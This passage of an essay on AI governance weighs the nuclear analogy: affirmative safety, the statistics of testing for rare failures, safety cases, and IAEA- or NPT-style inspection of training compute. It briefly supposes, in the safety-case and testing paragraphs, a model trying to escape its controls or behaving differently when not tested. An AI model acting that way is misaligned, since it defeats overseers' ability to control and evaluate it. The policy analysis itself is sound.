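The equivalent proposal for AI is "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show that certain risks are below limits set in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) traces it to a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell want a similar barrier before release. The EU requires developers to test their largest models but does not require a license. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a federal review of new models, though a bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*,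 Hatheway (2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and contrasted it with the trials that drug companies must conduct.

Developers cannot do the reactor calculation for an AI model, because it has no components with known failure rates, as a reactor's pumps have. Testing the whole model is a poor substitute. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, all typical of real use, on a model that behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) adds that nuclear technology changes slowly, and recommends learning from finance, where risks change within seconds.

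Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that safety cases, which Bengio and his co-authors also want, can still be used for AI. The argument in a safety case need not produce a single probability. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage, or that the controls on it would hold even if it tried to escape. Both claims are easier to check than a one-in-a-million failure rate, though the first becomes less convincing as models become more capable. Kierans and colleagues also warn that paperwork can hide a danger. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking risks that it found uncomfortable.

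### International inspection

IAEA inspectors use an agreed measure of danger when they check a country's declared nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

Altman often mentions the IAEA when people ask how to regulate AI, according to Minval. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with adequate domestic rules could have powerful AI chips. Chips would take the place of uranium. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would keep 10,000 such chips busy for

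10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. An inspector could look for that many chips and the electricity they use.

Critics point to several differences between AI and nuclear technology. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and keep such weapons under tight control, whereas private companies build frontier AI for profit. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without training it again. AI also has uses throughout the economy, so the same chips might train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Computing power is only a rough substitute because better methods let developers do more with fewer operations.

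*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training still needs very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, even if the trained model is easy to copy. It also argues that the leading countries largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of specific abilities can replace speculation about the danger. These are good reasons to inspect large training runs, but they do not address models that have already leaked.

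Some critics add that nothing has yet united governments over AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did over nuclear weapons. The failed talks of 1946 suggest that Hiroshima united them less than these critics assume.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single institution. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This standard is easy to meet, because it lets any difference between AI and nuclear technology count as a lesson rather than as evidence against the comparison. She also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth or making recommendations, so her sample favours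 writers who found it useful.

No international body inspects AI development in late 2026. The United States and China have agreed only on a channel for incidents. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits could eventually verify a treaty between the two countries, perhaps from late 2027 if governments and companies invest heavily now.

Inspection was also only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Minval notes that South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure. For AI, the countries that would have to apply such pressure are the ones leading the race to develop it.
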